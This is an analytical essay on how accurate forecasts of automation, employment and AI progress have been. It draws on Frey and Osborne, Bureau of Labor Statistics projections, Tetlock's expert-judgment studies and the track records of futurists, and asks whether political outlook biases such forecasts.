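In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. Like Blinder, they were estimating what would be technically possible, and they wrote that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". But *Behind the headline number* (Coelli and Borland, 2019) points out that they also described some jobs as likely to go "relatively soon", which is a forecast.

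Frey and Osborne asked a group of machine learning experts whether computers could do all the work in each of 70 occupations, and the experts said yes for 37. Frey and Osborne then used a statistical model to relate those answers to nine features of the jobs, such as originality and persuasion, and to estimate the probability of automation for 702 occupations. They counted everyone in an occupation above 70% as at high risk. The share of workers at high risk depends heavily on that threshold. Using slightly different employment data, Coelli and Borland found that it was 64% with a threshold of 50%, and 31% with a threshold of 90%.

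ITIF's *Unfortunately, Technology Will Not Eliminate Many Jobs* (2017) criticises Frey and Osborne for not examining all 702 occupations by hand. Blinder did roughly that, but another researcher might rate the same jobs differently. Both methods produced figures that look more objective than the judgements behind them.

Coelli and Borland also found that between 2013 and 2018, employment grew by about 7.4% in high-risk occupations and about 10.9% in the others, a difference that could easily be chance. The exact probabilities predicted growth somewhat better, but they added nothing useful once Coelli and Borland accounted for whether jobs were routine and whether they were manual. The number of personal care aides, a supposedly high-risk job, grew from 1.14 million to over 2 million.

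This was a fair test of whether the ratings help predict employment, but it covered only five years, and AI has improved greatly since 2018. It doesn't prove that the experts were wrong about what computers could eventually do. Even Handel, who is careful about most of these distinctions, calls the 47% figure a forecast that nearly half of all jobs would disappear. If that were the claim, history would be strong evidence against it, because occupations shrinking by at least 25% a decade accounted for only 9% of jobs between 1999 and 2018.

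### How well the government did

The Bureau of Labor Statistics is a useful comparison because it has published ten-year projections for decades and checks them afterwards. Its staff forecast how fast each industry will grow and how the mix of occupations within it will change. The economist Enghin Atalay notes that academic projections usually focus on individual factors. Rifkin, for example, focused on computers, and Blinder on trade.

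The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Projections Evaluation*, published in 2026, reports that the Bureau correctly projected whether 86% of occupational groups would grow or shrink between 2014 and 2024. That is equivalent to being right about 19 of the 22 major groups. Only four groups shrank, so a forecast that every group would grow would have been right about 18 of them, or 82%.

The Bureau also compared its projections with a simple model in which every occupation keeps the same share of jobs. The experts' work made the projections only slightly more accurate than this model. The projections put about 4.8% of jobs in the wrong major occupational group, compared with 5.8% for the model. When jobs were divided into hundreds of detailed occupations, the figures were 9.8% and 10.6%.

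The Bureau is more often right about the direction of change than about its size. Handel's figures for 2008 to 2018 include some large misses:

| Occupation | Projected change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | −2.9% | −41.3% |
| Telemarketers | −11.1% | −50.9% |
| Reservation and ticket agents | +8.1% | −20.5% |
| Customer service representatives | +17.7% | +32.0% |
| Interpreters and translators | +22.2% | +49.4% |
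| All 27 occupations that Handel studied | +7.8% | +7.5% |

Handel chose these 27 occupations because writers on automation had used them as examples of jobs at risk. The Bureau projected their total employment almost exactly, but badly underestimated how much some would shrink and others would grow. Heppner (2025), in *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?*, finds more generally that the mix of jobs changed two to three times as much as projected. Fullerton, Andreassen and Veneri, in *Evaluating the 1995 BLS projections*, report an earlier example, in which the Bureau foresaw that the number of typists would decline but not how steeply.

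These errors don't consistently favour one political side. The Bureau projected too much job growth for 2008 to 2018 (10.1%, against an actual 6.6%) and too little for 2014 to 2024 (6.5%, against an actual 12.9%). Some of its worst errors had nothing to do with technology. Wyatt found that the Bureau expected 61.4% of women to be in the labour force in 2006, because the share had risen for decades, but the actual figure was 59.4%. The Bureau also relied on population projections that greatly underestimated immigration. These two errors partly offset each other, so its projection of the total labour force was only 1.7% too low.

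But the Bureau's method rests on an economic assumption, full employment in the final year of the projection, so it could never have predicted the mass unemployment that Rifkin expected. That assumption has usually worked well, but it would fail if AI caused the mass unemployment that some people fear.

### Whether the errors followed outlook

The table separates what each forecaster got wrong about technology from what they got wrong about its effects.

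| Forecaster | Outlook | Technology | Effects on the economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rifkin | Left | Expected too much | Too pessimistic |
| Schwartz and Leyden | Free trade and open markets | Expected too much | Too optimistic |
| Krugman | Liberal | Expected too little | Too pessimistic |
| Blinder | Free-trading Democrat | About right | Too pessimistic so far |

The errors about effects fit the stereotypes, since the three left-of-centre economists were too pessimistic and the two enthusiasts for markets were too optimistic. This is weak evidence, because people remember these forecasts partly for being so extreme and so typical of the people who made them. The new economy debate doesn't fit the stereotypes, since Clinton's advisers and a Republican central banker were both optimistic. Political outlook also explains little about the technology column. Rifkin and Krugman were both on the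 left, but Rifkin thought computers would replace most workers and Krugman thought the internet would hardly matter.

Rifkin and the pair of Schwartz and Leyden had different politics and disagreed about who would benefit from higher productivity. But the end of work and the long boom both required productivity to grow much faster than it did, and both forecasts failed partly for that reason. In Rifkin's scenario, if computers had replaced 90 million of 124 million workers while output stayed the same, the remaining 34 million would each have produced 3.6 times as much. Over 25 years, that requires productivity growth of 5.3% a year.

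Free traders in both parties made the most damaging mistake about adjustment. Many expected American workers to recover quickly from competition with China because the country as a whole would gain from trade. Manufacturing employment fell from about 17.3 million in 2000 to 11.5 million in early 2010. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson later found that the places most exposed to Chinese imports still had fewer people in work more than a decade afterwards. Blinder was right that economists neglected the transition, but the worst of it came in factories, not the offices he was writing about.

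Optimists such as Schwartz and Leyden also expected productivity gains to reach most workers through higher wages. A review by the Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that productivity growth has historically raised wages, but that owners of capital could take a growing share of the gains. The share of American business income that went to workers did fall by several percentage points after 2000. Rifkin's worry about who would benefit from computers therefore looks better founded than his forecast of employment.

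National figures can hide this kind of damage. In 2007, after the US had lost millions of manufacturing jobs, unemployment was only 4.6%. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) describes a possible parallel in white-collar industries such as banking, software and consulting. These industries on average added 569,000 jobs a year from 2010 to 2019 but lost 191,000 a year in the three years to early 2026, while the economy grew strongly. Companies may partly be correcting for hiring too many people during the pandemic, so AI's share of the losses is unclear.

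## Which forecasters were more accurate, and what reduces partisan error

Famous forecasts like Rifkin's and Krugman's are a poor sample, because people remember many of them for having failed. In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting forecasts from a large group of experts before anyone knew the outcomes, and he also recorded the experts' political views. His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) is still the best direct test of whether left-wing or right-wing forecasters are more accurate.

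### Twenty years of expert forecasts

Tetlock recruited 284 people who worked on politics and economics in universities, government, business and journalism. They typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years' experience, according to jasoncollins.blog's *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*. For each question, he asked them how likely each of three outcomes was. For example, a country's economic growth might be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or higher. The Long Now Foundation (2007) puts the total at 28,000 forecasts, while WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* gives more than 82,000. The larger figure probably counts the probability of each outcome separately.

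Tetlock scored the experts on calibration and on discrimination, which is how well a forecaster separates events that happen from events that don't. Someone who gives all three outcomes an equal chance is perfectly calibrated, since exactly one of the three always happens, but has no discrimination.

The experts did only slightly better than this equal-chances rule. They did far better than Berkeley undergraduates, but worse than simple rules such as assuming that recent trends would continue. Neither years of experience nor forecasting within their own field made much difference. In *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* (Knowledge at Wharton), Tetlock describes serious overconfidence as the book's major finding.

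Conservatives and liberals were about equally accurate, as were optimists and pessimists. The optimists included "boomsters", who expected human ingenuity to keep economies growing, and the pessimists included "doomsters", who expected shortages and environmental damage to end that growth. Experts with moderate views were somewhat more accurate than those with extreme ones.

Thinking style mattered more. Borrowing from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, Tetlock called some experts hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big idea, such as Marxism or the free market, and others foxes, who draw on many small ideas and distrust grand theories. Foxes were better on both calibration and discrimination. The worst forecasts came from hedgehogs with extreme views who were predicting the distant future of their own subject.

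Forecasters on the left and right could be equally accurate and still make opposite errors, and Tetlock's results hint at this. The hedgehogs' average forecast was more accurate than 95% of individual hedgehogs, while the foxes' average beat only about 70% of individual foxes. Averaging removes errors only when they point in different directions, so the hedgehogs must have made large errors that partly cancelled out, some of which may have been political.

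Foxes also changed their minds more when events went against their predictions. They revised their beliefs by about 59% of the amount Bayes' rule required, and hedgehogs by about 19%. If the rule called for lowering a probability from 80% to 50%, a typical fox would have lowered it to about 62% and a typical hedgehog to about 74%.

Both kinds of expert tended to ignore the possibility that their theory was wrong. Consider an economist who is 70% sure that labour markets will adjust well to AI. If they do, the economist puts the chance of large job losses at 10%, and if they don't, at 60%. The overall forecast should be

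0.70 × 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.25, or 25%

Most of Tetlock's experts reasoned in a way that would give 10%. People of any political view can make this mistake, but it makes political disagreements look larger because each side forecasts as if its own theory were certain.

Bryan Caplan, a libertarian economist, thinks Tetlock was too hard on experts. He argues that the questions were difficult and left out silly answers, such as growth of a million per cent, which made the equal-chances rule look better than it is. But academics also struggled in a later tournament, described in the UCLA Anderson Review, in which 120 teams made nearly 550 forecasts of social change. Their forecasts were less accurate than the average non-expert prediction on eight of 12 topics.

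### Forecasts 25 years ahead

In 1988 and 1997 Tetlock also asked a few dozen people for forecasts up to 25 years ahead. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored them once the 25 years were over. Specialists in nuclear proliferation had an average Brier score of 0.034 on which countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons, compared with 0.057 for other forecasters. When the specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. But specialists in border disputes were no better than other forecasters at predicting changes to borders.

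In 1997 Tetlock also asked 34 forecasters how fragile they thought nuclear deterrence was. Those who thought it fragile gave a much higher probability of nuclear war within 25 years, with a correlation of 0.68. But their views on deterrence were unrelated to how much they expected nuclear weapons to spread. So an outlook can strongly influence one forecast without affecting a closely related one. Researchers who study AI forecasts should therefore test forecasts about capabilities, jobs and catastrophe separately.

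No nuclear war happened, so the people who trusted deterrence got better scores. Tetlock and colleagues calculated what the scores would have been if a war had broken out between 1997 and 2007. The proliferation specialists, who had given war a lower probability, would have scored 0.85 instead of 0.01, and the others 0.73 instead of 0.06 (lower scores are better). Similarly, each year without an AI catastrophe improves the record of people who think one unlikely, whether or not they have good reasons.

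For rare events, Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability a person gave to what happened. If a catastrophe occurs, someone who gave it a 1% chance and someone who gave it a 0.1% chance get almost the same Brier score, 0.98 and 0.998. Their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 6.9, so the second person's penalty for being too confident is about 50% larger.

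### How experts explained their failures

When Tetlock asked experts about their failed forecasts, few concluded that their theory was wrong. The table lists their main excuses, each with an example of what a forecaster might say.

| Excuse | Example |
|---|---|
| I was almost right | The Soviet Communist Party would have kept power if the plotters of the August 1991 coup had been better organised |
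| I was only too early | Canada didn't break up in the 1990s, but Quebec will leave eventually |
| I made the right mistake | It was safer to overestimate the Soviet Union than to underestimate it |
| Something unforeseeable happened | Asia's boom would have continued without the financial panic of 1997 |
| Nobody tested my theory properly | Market reforms would have made Russia rich if its government had carried them out fully |
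| Nobody can predict politics | One accident can change the course of history |
| I didn't really get it wrong | I gave that outcome a much higher chance than your records show |

Some of these excuses can be valid. The 1991 coup might have succeeded, and a forecaster who gave the Party a 70% chance of surviving may have been right about the odds. But many experts said their own forecasts had nearly come true, and almost none said the same of an opponent's. When Tetlock adjusted the scores for near misses and for errors on the side of caution, the hedgehogs still did worse than the foxes.

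Hedgehogs who ask for more time can't all be proved right, because they held many different ideologies and expected the world to move in incompatible directions. Someone who predicts mass unemployment from AI by 2030 and someone who predicts a boom could both say in 2030 that they were early. To prevent this, they would have to state now what they expect by which date, and what would make them give up their theory.

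### The record of technology forecasters

Nobody seems to have compared the accuracy of left-wing and right-wing technology forecasters across a large sample. Several people have scored well-known futurists, but the scorers disagree, which shows how much a futurist's accuracy rating depends on who does the scoring.

In 2022 the programmer Dan Luu reviewed people on Wikipedia's list of futurists whose predictions were old enough to check. Luu put Ray Kurzweil's accuracy at 7%, the physicist Michio Kaku's at 3% and the business writer Patrick Dixon's at 10%. Several others had made too few clear predictions to score. Luu thought that most of the futurists knew their subjects only superficially and applied one or two big ideas everywhere, such as ever-accelerating progress. People with deep technical knowledge did better, including the programmer Steve Yegge, who scored about 50%. The futurists'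 poor results resemble those of Tetlock's hedgehogs, but the comparison between the futurists and the more successful forecasters is weak because Luu chose the latter from memory.

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the funder Open Philanthropy, was more generous in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022). He had asked the company Arb Research to find and score predictions in the non-fiction of the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Most of the predictions looked at least 30 years ahead. Karnofsky left out ambiguous cases and near misses when calculating the share that were right. Luu objected that a near miss is still a miss. The middle column below counts all the excluded cases as wrong, which is stricter than Luu proposed.

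| Writer | Right, by Karnofsky's method | Right if excluded cases count as wrong | Right among difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 44% | 35% | 48% |
| Clarke | 47% | 40% | 58% |
| Heinlein | 32% | 28% | 6% |

The stricter count lowers the scores but doesn't change the order. The larger disagreement is about what counts as a good score. Asimov's 1964 prediction that people would read documents on the screens of their phones by 2014 deserves more credit than Heinlein's prediction that nobody would invent time travel. Nobody recorded what well-informed people of the time thought of each prediction, so there is no baseline for judging a score of 44%. Luu also thinks Karnofsky consistently rounded in favour of a conclusion he already held, that people should take long-range forecasts about AI seriously.

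Asimov was a liberal and Heinlein leaned libertarian, but three writers are too few to show whether politics affected their accuracy. Many of Heinlein's mistakes were about space travel, which enthusiasts of all kinds expected to advance faster than it did.

Careful readers can disagree even about whether a single prediction was right. In 1949 Heinlein wrote that space travel would arrive in much less than 50 years. Arb marked this wrong because the passage was about old people retiring to the Moon. A commenter on Karnofsky's post argued that it should count as right, since Heinlein wrote it eight years before the first satellite. The same commenter persuaded Arb to withdraw a point it had given Heinlein for predicting that a central computer would control all aircraft.

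Kurzweil's record shows the same problem on a larger scale.

| Scorer | Predictions scored | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 made since the 1990s | 86% right, including 12 that were "essentially correct" |
| Volunteers organised by Stuart Armstrong | His 1999 predictions about 2009 | About as many true or weakly true as false or weakly false |
| Volunteers organised by Stuart Armstrong | His 1999 predictions about 2019 | 52% false, and nearly three times as many false or weakly false as true or weakly true |
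| Luu | 59 from a list on Wikipedia | 7% right |

These scorers' results differ partly because they used different lists, but strictness clearly matters too. When Luu averaged the ratings that Armstrong's volunteers gave each of 105 predictions about 2019, only three came out plainly true and 32 plainly false. The other 70 fell in between, so a generous scorer and a strict one could report very different results from the same ratings.

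Overconfidence is easier to establish. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, reports that a panel of eight experts later judged about 45% of them accurate. Kahn and Wiener had said they would probably agree with 90–95% of the forecasts. If that meant a probability of 92.5% for each, their Brier score was

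0.45 × 0.075² + 0.55 × 0.925² = 0.47

which is much worse than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50% every time. Muehlhauser admits that their wording leaves some doubt about how confident they were.

Pessimists have made similar mistakes. The biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, and later changed this to "the 1970s and 1980s". In 1980 he bet the free-market economist Julian Simon that five metals would become more expensive over the next decade. The inflation-adjusted prices of all five fell, and Ehrlich paid Simon. Later analyses found that Ehrlich would have won in most other ten-year periods since 1900, so the bet is weaker evidence of who better understood the world than supporters of either side usually assume.

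According to *Futurism's Track Record*, futurists have predicted fairly well what technology would be able to do, but they have expected it too early and have been poor at predicting its effects on society. The post is based on wide reading rather than a systematic count. The internet optimists fit this description well, since they were right about cheap networks but wrong about governments.

### AI forecasts that have come due

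Forecasts of AI capability from the early 2020s, by contrast, were mostly too low. In 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of how well AI would do on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The forecasters expected the best system to solve about 13% of the problems by June 2022, and it solved about 50%. Sarma and colleagues report that both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on such tests. By the second year machine learning researchers had become better calibrated, but superforecasters' estimates were still too low.

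The same thing happened in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, whose 169 participants also answered 38 questions that were resolved by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes how far AI exceeded expectations on MATH, on MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects) and on QuALITY (questions about long texts). The table's expert figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute (2025).

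| Test | Probability experts gave to the result | Probability superforecasters gave to the result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |

If these were yes-or-no questions about whether AI would do this well, the experts' average Brier score would be 0.50 and the superforecasters' 0.77, both far worse than saying 50% each time. Yet the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Both were too optimistic about climate technology, expecting faster progress on clean hydrogen and on removing carbon dioxide from the air, so their misjudgment of AI didn't come from expecting every technology to change slowly.

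By late 2026 the underestimate looks even larger. These tests no longer distinguish between the best AI systems, which now prove theorems that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove for decades.

Caplan made a similar mistake after winning all 23 of his public bets that had been settled by 2022. He usually bet against someone else's bold claim, which works well most of the time. Someone who takes only bets with a 97% chance of winning has about an even chance of winning 23 in a row. He also had some luck. In 2008 he bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, and Britain left 31 days after the deadline.

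In January 2023 ChatGPT got a D on Caplan's labour economics exam. He then bet Matthew Barnett, who studies AI progress, that no AI would reliably earn As on his exams before 2029. GPT-4 got an A that March, and Caplan later lost the bet. His politics don't explain the mistake well, because a libertarian who admires innovation has no obvious political reason to expect a private company's technology to improve slowly. His betting record is a better explanation. He has won 23 bets by doubting dramatic change, which gives him a strong reason to doubt it again.

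Other forecasters have overestimated AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives an example from SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI systems can fix real software faults. The best score was 72% when the survey began, and some forecasters expected about 90% by the end of 2025 because scores often rise quickly at that stage. The best systems reached only about 80%.

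Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at geopolitical forecasting is also close to failing. The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares AI systems with professional forecasters. According to Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), a team of the ten best AI systems statistically tied with a team of ten professionals. Professionals had been far ahead in spring 2025. A tie doesn't refute the prediction, but AI's improvement since then makes it less likely to hold.

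None of these projects recorded forecasters' politics, so a small political effect could have gone unnoticed. But superforecasters and AI experts, who disagree greatly about extinction risk, both underestimated AI progress. A shared belief that AI would improve gradually explains this better than party loyalty does.

Politics should also matter least on these questions, because nearly all of them concern what AI can do. People's politics are more likely to influence forecasts of jobs, growth and government, and few of those forecasts have reached their target dates. For example, Amodei suggested unemployment of 10–20% by 2030, and the Wharton estimate is that AI will add 1.5% to output by 2035.

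### What makes partisans more accurate

Several experiments have found ways to reduce partisan error, mostly on questions with known answers. Paying people for accuracy narrows the gap between parties, though partly because it makes people less likely to give answers they don't believe. Showing people others' estimates can also help, even when everyone in the group supports the same party.

For a 2019 paper, Joshua Becker, Ethan Porter and Damon Centola put Democrats in groups with other Democrats, and Republicans with other Republicans, and asked them factual questions on which the parties usually disagree. People answered, saw the average answer of a few others in their group, and then revised their own. Their answers became more accurate and the two parties moved closer together, even though people saw answers only from their own party.

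This can happen if people who are nearly right change their answers less than people who are badly wrong. Suppose the true figure is 4 and four people say 4, 6, 8 and 10, so their average is 7. After seeing the average, the first person moves a tenth of the way towards it and the others move halfway. They now say 4.3, 6.5, 7.5 and 8.5, and the average improves to 6.7. But if the person who said 10 moves only a tenth of the way and the others move halfway, the answers become 5.5, 6.5, 7.5 and 9.7, and the average worsens to 7.3.

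The method may therefore work less well among experts. Tetlock's hedgehogs were less accurate than the foxes and slower to change their minds, a combination that makes the average worse. But he measured how experts responded to events, and they may respond differently to colleagues.

An earlier experiment, published by Douglas Guilbeault, Becker and Centola in 2018, used an actual forecast. Liberals and conservatives saw a NASA graph of shrinking Arctic sea ice and estimated how much there would be in 2025. Conservatives were more likely to misread the trend. When participants saw one another's answers without any political labels, both groups became more accurate and the gap between them disappeared. Most of the benefit was lost when the screen also showed the two parties' logos. So organisers of AI forecasting panels should probably hide participants' politics while they exchange estimates.

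Open political disagreement can help when people have to produce something together. In a 2019 paper, Feng Shi and colleagues studied the editors of more than 200,000 Wikipedia articles, and inferred each editor's politics from whether they mostly worked on liberal or conservative topics. Articles by politically mixed teams were of higher quality than articles by one-sided teams or by teams of moderates. The mixed teams argued more, but under Wikipedia's rules they could settle arguments by asking for sources. The study doesn't prove that mixing caused the higher quality, since editors choose what to work on. It also measured the quality of articles rather than the accuracy of forecasts.

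Experiments also support thinking through the opponent's case. In 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston repeated an earlier experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty judged two studies. Asking participants to be as fair as a judge made no difference, but asking whether they would have rated the same study as highly if it had reached the opposite result removed the bias. Readers of a report on AI and jobs can ask themselves the same question.

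However, people who can state each other's case may still disagree. In the eight-week project on AI risk, sceptics and concerned participants could summarise each other's arguments well but still ended with hugely different forecasts. Stating an opponent's case can correct unequal scrutiny of evidence, but it won't remove a disagreement that comes from different priors.

Forecasting may itself reduce partisan error. In 2019 Barbara Mellers, Tetlock and Hal Arkes reported that people's political attitudes became more moderate after they took part in forecasting tournaments. Someone deciding whether an event has a 60% or 70% chance has to think about how it might not happen, and will eventually find out how often they were wrong.

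### A study that could settle the question

To find out whether politics distorts AI forecasts, researchers would need to combine methods they have so far used separately. They would need a large sample, since detecting a correlation of 0.1 takes nearly 800 people, and it should include similar numbers from the left and right. Few conservatives belong to the communities that discuss AI risk most, so researchers would have to recruit elsewhere, such as among business economists and engineers.

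Researchers should record participants' politics before mentioning AI, because a person who has just predicted mass unemployment might describe their economic views as further left than usual. The questionnaire should have separate economic and social scales as well as a question about party. It should also ask about employers, investments and hopes for superintelligence, so that the study can test other explanations for people's forecasts. Finally, it should ask what people want to happen separately from what they expect.

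The forecasts should be conditional, to separate beliefs about AI from beliefs about its effects. But nobody can score a conditional forecast if its condition never occurs. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues gave rapid progress by 2030 an average chance of only 14%, so researchers could probably never score forecasts that assume it. Paired questions would solve this, because researchers could always score one of the two. The first question could ask how many customer service jobs there will be at the end of 2029 if more than 30% of American firms use AI by the end of 2028, and the second could ask the same thing if 30% or fewer do.

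Forecasters should not divide the future into too many scenarios. Tetlock once asked experts about the break-up of Canada, first as a simple question and then as a long list of detailed possibilities. The probabilities for the detailed list should have added up to 1, but their sum averaged 1.58, and 2.09 among foxes, who were otherwise the better forecasters. Detailed stories about AI could inflate forecasts in the same way, and would affect foxes most.

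Sarma and colleagues recommend frequent tournaments on AI milestones between six months and two years away. For a study of politics, the questions should also cover wages, hiring, company profits and government action, and should come from several countries and industries. If all of them concern American office jobs, one recession could make every pessimist look right. With an average correlation of 0.2 between outcomes, 40 questions contain only as much information as

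40 / (1 + 39 × 0.2) = 4.5

independent ones. Recruiting more forecasters wouldn't fix this.

Following the same people through the 2028 presidential election would help separate a lasting outlook from loyalty to whoever is in power, as Kay and colleagues did with growth forecasts. Supporters of each explanation should also say beforehand which results would change their minds and by how much, as Tetlock and colleagues propose, so that nobody can use the usual excuses.

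The results could then distinguish between the main explanations. If the left and right erred in opposite directions and resisted unwelcome evidence, that would point to ideology. If one side consistently forecast better across unrelated questions, that would point to real knowledge of institutions. If the two sides gave similar answers once they agreed about how quickly firms would adopt AI, the dispute would be mainly about adoption.

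Such a study could produce useful results within two or three years, but mostly about jobs, growth and policy. The Forecasting Research Institute found little relationship between how accurately people answered the short-term questions in its 2022 tournament and what they forecast about human extinction. Accurate forecasts of hiring in 2028 would therefore be weak evidence about who is right on extinction by 2100.
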